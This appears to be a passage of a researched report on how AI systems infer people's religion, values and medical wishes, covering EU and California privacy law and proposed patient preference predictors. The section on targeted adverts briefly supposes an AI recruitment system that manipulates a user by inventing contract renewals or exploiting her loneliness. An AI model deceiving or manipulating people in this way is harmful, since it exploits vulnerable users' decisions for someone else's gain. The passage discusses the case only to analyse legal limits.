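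Suppose that 200 of the assistant's 1,000 users are practising Catholics. If 30% of them make such a request, compared with 5% of the others, the requests come from 60 Catholics and 40 other people, so the guess is right 60% of the time. If requests for a traditional Easter cake were also six times as common among Catholics, and the two clues were independent, seeing both would raise this to 90%. But the clues aren't independent here, because her parents' religion explains both.

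The mistake would not excuse the company under the Court's rulings. The note concerns religion, and it is probably accurate about her parents, who may never have used the assistant and have not agreed to anything. The company would also struggle to justify the note on other grounds. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives the Court's test for data that a company says it needs to fulfil a contract. The processing must be "objectively indispensable", and an assistant can suggest a lentil stew without recording anyone's religion. The company would therefore need Ines's explicit consent, and a general agreement to personalised answers is probably too vague. She could still give valid consent if the company dominated its market, but the company would have to prove that she gave it freely.

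It is harder to say whether the company may keep the recipe requests themselves, because someone could infer religion from them even if the assistant does not. Mondaq's *May you inadvertently be processing special category data* considers a shop that sells halal food, and concludes that the Court's reasoning suggests the shop's sales records are sensitive if they allow such an inference. Taken literally, this reasoning would cover more data as models improve. Even posts about science or health might count, since models can often guess a person's political party from them. If companies had to ask for explicit consent before storing almost anything, people would stop reading the consent requests.

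British guidance avoids this by focusing on whether the company intends to make the inference. That gives a clearer rule, since keeping a shopping list would be ordinary processing and labelling someone a Catholic would not. But it protects people less when nobody writes the label down, for instance if an advertising system learns to show adverts for Catholic charities to people with chats like Ines's. The Court's approach covers this case, but it leaves companies unsure where the limit is.

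### Targeted adverts and manipulation

Two newer EU laws regulate what companies do with inferences. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show people adverts based on profiling that uses the special categories, even if they consent. A platform therefore could not use Ines's supposed Catholicism to show her the charity's advert, but it could use her concern for security to show her the recruitment agency's, because security is not a special category. The ban fits social networks better than assistants, because it covers services that store users' content and spread it to the public, which a private chat does not do.

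The AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The agency might break the first rule if its AI invented ten years of contract renewals and Ines lost her home as a result. If it only waited until she was lonely, the case would be much less clear, because the second rule doesn't list loneliness. The Act also bans systems that deduce a person's religion from biometric data such as a face, but this ban doesn't cover inferences from recipes.

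These bans have applied since February 2025. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted to amend the Act. According to its announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), the changes postpone some obligations but keep the main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the member states gave final approval later that month.

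### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a leaked draft would have limited the strict rules to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. Ines's recipes would have had only ordinary protection, and much of what the Court had decided since 2022 would no longer have applied.

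The Commission dropped this idea before publishing the proposal (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published proposal still contained a narrower general definition of personal data. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and the EDPS, the regulator for EU institutions, strongly urged lawmakers to reject that definition. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition.

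They also want to make it easier to use personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls their text "digital expropriation" because, on its reading, the text presumes that a company's interest in developing or using AI outweighs people's right to privacy. People could object, but noyb points out that they already have this right. The regulators are more moderate, saying that companies can already rely on a legitimate interest for AI in some cases, so the law doesn't need a special provision. The change would matter for inferences because at present a company has to weigh its interests against those of its users. If the law presumed the outcome of that weighing, Ines would have to find out about the processing and object to it.

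Another proposed exception would cover sensitive data that end up in an AI system incidentally. It might allow a company to keep the Lent recipes, but probably not to save a note that Ines is Catholic, because the company would have created that label deliberately. The regulators welcome the aim but want a clearer scope and safeguards for as long as the system is in use. None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position and that Parliament is expected to agree its own in February, after which the two sides can negotiate.

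### Inferences in California

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or behaviour, which would easily cover values. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see its inferences too, even if it produced them internally from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as the algorithm it used.

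If Ines lived in California, she could therefore ask a company covered by the law whether it had marked her as a Catholic, and have the mistake corrected. It is less certain that she could have it deleted, because the right to deletion covers information a business has collected from the person, which may not include the business's own conclusions. The company would not have needed her permission to mark her as a Catholic. The law mostly lets people opt out afterwards, for instance by telling a business not to sell their information.

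People can also limit how a business uses sensitive information about them, including their religious beliefs. But this right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics about them. The company's purpose therefore matters in California, as it does under British guidance, while the Court in Luxembourg considers it irrelevant.

### A right to reasonable inferences

European law protects religion better than values, and California's requires people to seek out what a company has inferred about them. In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would require companies to justify an inference in advance if it invades privacy, damages a reputation, or is hard to verify but affects important decisions. Inferences about values are very hard to verify, so the proposal would cover them whenever they affected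 an important decision.

A company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to its purpose, and whether its data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. In Ines's case, the company would have to explain why recipes are a fair basis for judging someone's faith and why it needs to know her faith to suggest dinner. That need would be hard to explain even if the inference were accurate. The proposal therefore restricts correct inferences as well as wrong ones, unlike a rule about accuracy alone.

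One difficulty is deciding what counts as reliable. A model that puts 60% of people on the correct side of the median does better than chance, but its guess would be a poor reason to refuse someone a mortgage. The standard would have to depend on what a company does with the result, and companies and regulators would often disagree about it. Companies could also object that explaining their methods would expose trade secrets.

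A second objection is to the focus on the individual. Alicia Solow-Niederman, another legal scholar, argued in 2022 that privacy law concentrates on the relationship between a person and the company that collects their data, and so overlooks the people to whom the company later applies what it has learned. A right to challenge an inference helps only those who discover it and have time to complain. Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirement to justify inferences in advance partly answers this because it does not depend on complaints, but a regulator would have to check the justifications.

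The Court's later rulings have also made the proposal less urgent for religion, politics and health. It would help most with things not on the GDPR's list, such as Ines's concern for security.

### Does a wrong inference do less harm?

Monteiro's participants were uncomfortable with inaccurate inferences more often than with accurate ones, even though a wrong inference leaves a person's secrets intact. They rated about 34 inferences as inaccurate, and 22 of these (about 65%) made them uncomfortable, compared with 15 of the 166 accurate ones (about 9%). The difference is large enough to take seriously, although some people may have called an inference wrong because they disliked it, and discomfort during a study is not the same as harm.

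The harm an inference does depends on who acts on it. If an employer turns Ines down because it thinks she is Catholic, she loses the job whether or not the guess is right. If an assistant wrongly infers that she wants safety above all, it may talk her out of a job she would have loved, whereas a correct inference would have helped her. Someone trying to exploit her fear of losing her job does more harm when the guess is right. More accurate inference therefore reduces the harm from a well-meaning assistant and increases the harm from a manipulator, but it doesn't help an applicant whom an employer would reject whether the guess was right or wrong.

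Correcting a wrong inference can also mean revealing private information. To get the note about Catholicism changed, Ines might have to tell the company what she does believe, which she had never mentioned and may prefer to keep private. For sensitive subjects, deleting the inference would often be better for her than correcting it.

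## Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Unlike Ines, a patient in a coma can't correct an assistant's guess about them or ask the company to delete it. Doctors still need to know what the patient would want, and because nobody can ask the patient, inference is easier to justify here than anywhere else.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old married woman who cannot speak for herself. Her heart stopped at home, and the lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no advance directive, a document that says which treatments someone wants if they become unable to decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

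In many countries, relatives deciding for a patient who cannot speak are supposed to use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A model can help only with the question. The main alternative is to do whatever is best for the patient overall, but that often depends on how she would weigh length of life against quality of life.

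### How often relatives are right

Researchers test relatives by asking people which treatments they would want in an imagined situation and asking a relative to predict the answers. These tests mostly measure preferences for particular treatments, not values. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. However, two small studies listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found better predictions after such discussions, so talking may still be worthwhile.

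The 68% should be compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer. In a 2013 study of hypothetical strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so predicting "yes" for everybody would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios, so the surrogates knew almost nothing about how one patient's wishes differed from another's.

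Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, found something similar among 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland. If they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment, but only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer, though some of the rest ticked "no idea". More than 80% believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. This confidence had some basis, since people who said they knew the wishes very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than people who said they didn't.

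### Predicting from what other people want

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease gets pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts into a computer, which might report that 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics.

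They didn't have data this detailed, so they tested a much cruder rule based on opinion polls. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Surrogates did better here than in the full review, probably because the scenarios were easier. The rule matched their accuracy using no information about the patient except the medical situation.

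In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys of people's backgrounds, health, attitudes and treatment wishes, so that a statistical model could estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics replied that even an accurate prediction of this kind would not respect S, because it would rest on her age and sex instead of her own reasons. The model would also predict her wishes wrongly if most young women would refuse the feeding tube but she would have wanted it.

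### A model trained on one person's writings

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, to answer this criticism. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient.

| Step | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gather emails, posts, health records, questionnaire answers and perhaps purchases | The material contains evidence of what the patient would want when gravely ill |
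| Train | Fine-tune the model, repeating the medically relevant material more often | The model learns the patient's preferences and not just their style |
| Ask | Describe the situation and ask what the patient would want, how strongly, and how involved the family should be | The preferences carry over to a situation the patient may never have considered |
| Decide | Relatives and doctors weigh the prediction with other evidence | They can tell a well-founded prediction from a fluent guess |

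The assumption about training is particularly doubtful. Earp and colleagues point to models that convincingly imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett and three of the P4's own proposers, but imitating how Dennett argues is different from predicting whether he would want a ventilator. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, warn that a P4 could reproduce the most common view in its original training data. Digital twins have similarly often answered as a typical member of the person's group would.

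Earp and colleagues later replied to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), where they treat this as a technical problem that depends on how developers fine-tune the model. They may be right, but only testing can show whether they are.

### Few tests so far

Starke and Jox have since helped to build a predictor. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third included more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted people's choices more accurately than their partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

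The best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than predicting that everybody wanted resuscitation. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which draws on the same Swiss survey, 65.2% of people wanted it, so that prediction would be right about 65% of the time. The models also used survey answers, so they don't show what a language model could learn from someone's emails.

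NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a language-model prototype in Singapore that agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. It gives no baseline or number of participants. The project cites Sim, Foong and colleagues' *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study in which nine of 15 people revised a stated preference over five scenarios. If people change their minds while using such a system, some of the agreement may come from their answers shifting towards the system's. The prototype also learns from scenarios that people work through while they can still make decisions, so its result is weak evidence of how well AI can infer wishes from old messages.

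Other studies address the question less directly. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients based on real cancer patients' answers. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues report earlier findings that language models predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but they consider it unclear whether the models can predict an individual patient's choices.

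As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested the model they proposed. They hope that interviews like those in Park's study could raise its accuracy to "something like 85%", well above most relatives' accuracy. But Park's 85% is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it can't be compared with the relatives' 68%.

### Predicting a choice or serving a value

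Only 9.3% of the Swiss respondents knew how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and people who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A model that predicted their stated wishes perfectly would reproduce the effects of this mistake.

Earp and colleagues agree with one critic, Schwan, that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's values, even if the patient would have chosen differently. For example, doctors shouldn't rule out an intravenous drug just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. This standard is close to Railton's idea of what a fully informed person would want for themselves.

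Correcting for false hopes about resuscitation also makes a model harder to test. Researchers check predictions against what people say they would choose, so a model that made such corrections would score worse. Yet without some check, nobody could tell a helpful correction from one that overrides the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who were close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions from earlier data with what those people said shortly before losing it and, if they recovered, afterwards. Even then, a serious illness may have changed what they want.

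### Reasons and old emails

Starke and Jox object that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind their preferences, which a language model can't do. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If Grandpa has said that he wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can respect that wish without knowing the reason for it. This is a good answer when the wish is known, but when it is a guess, the family needs reasons to judge whether it is any good.

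A P4 could offer some. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing a 1990 email in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. But if that email exists, the family could read it themselves. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that where the record contains clear evidence of a patient's wishes, people should look at the evidence itself. Where it doesn't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, though its output appears to represent the patient's views. Fine-tuning also discards when John wrote something, to whom, and whether he was joking, and makes it practically impossible to trace an answer to its source.

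Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment.

The dilemma leaves out suggestive but unclear evidence. Suppose Ines's father never mentioned life support, but he refused a walking stick for a year after breaking his hip and once wrote that he pitied a neighbour who had to be fed. A model might combine dozens of such clues better than an exhausted daughter could. But a search tool could find them too, and Ines might know that he refused the stick out of vanity. The search tool is the safer choice until somebody shows that a P4 weighs such clues well.

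Neither tool can make an old post relevant to dying. Critics add that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people do the same when they plan their care with a doctor, for instance by stressing family or religion over personal freedom. That's true, but the conversation with the doctor is at least about the care they would want.

### Who bears the errors

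An overall accuracy figure can hide serious failures for a minority. Suppose that 75% of 900 patients would refuse a treatment, but only 40% of another 100, from a different religious community, would. A model that predicts refusal for everybody is right about 715 of the 1,000 patients, which is slightly more accurate than relatives were in the 2006 review. But it is wrong about a quarter of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one. Every error would deny treatment to someone who wanted it.

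Personal data could correct this, but only if they are equally good for everyone. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients. It also reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model could easily mistake distrust of a hospital for a wish for every possible treatment.

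### One opinion among several

Families may find it hard to go against a confident prediction. Some of Yun's participants deferred to a model even about their own values. Relatives know less about the patient's values than those participants knew about their own, and a P4 might write to them in the patient's own style. Earp and colleagues want its use to be optional, families to receive counselling, and humans to be responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the model could lead relatives to notice that they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's.

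In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for patients supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Patients may see this differently. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

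Suppose Ines is right about her father's wishes 68% of the time, and a model used as a second opinion is right 70% of the time. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand and their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right about 83% of the time. If they disagreed, the model would be right only 52% of the time. In practice, agreement is less reliable than this, because both are likely to miss an unusual wish.

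A prediction is therefore most useful as support for a decision the family already leans towards. In a case like S's, where the family is split, the prediction could settle the decision. Earp and colleagues report that Nikola Biller-Andorno and others think a model used to settle disputes should clearly outperform relatives. No P4 has yet clearly outperformed them.

### Permission while there is still time

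S never agreed to let a model read her messages. For patients like her, Earp and colleagues originally listed four options without choosing among them: asking a surrogate for consent, using only public information, going ahead without consent, or not using a P4. They now recommend starting only with explicit consent to each type of data, from the patient or a surrogate. A surrogate's consent is a poor substitute for S's own, because her husband could hand over messages she had sent her sister and deliberately kept from him, and the sister would have no say.

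Asking in advance is much better. People could decide whether they want a P4 at all, which sources it may use, and how much weight its prediction should get compared with their family's view. They could also have it draft an advance directive, then correct the draft themselves while they are still able to, as Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested. Ines's father could then delete the conclusion drawn from his walking stick, and doctors would have a statement he had approved instead of a guess.

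Many people will never do this, since decades of campaigns have failed to persuade most people to complete an advance directive. Earp and colleagues also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals. The case for a P4 is therefore strongest for patients who left no instructions and have no relatives or friends to consult, because a prediction, even a weak one, might be the only evidence of what they would have wanted.
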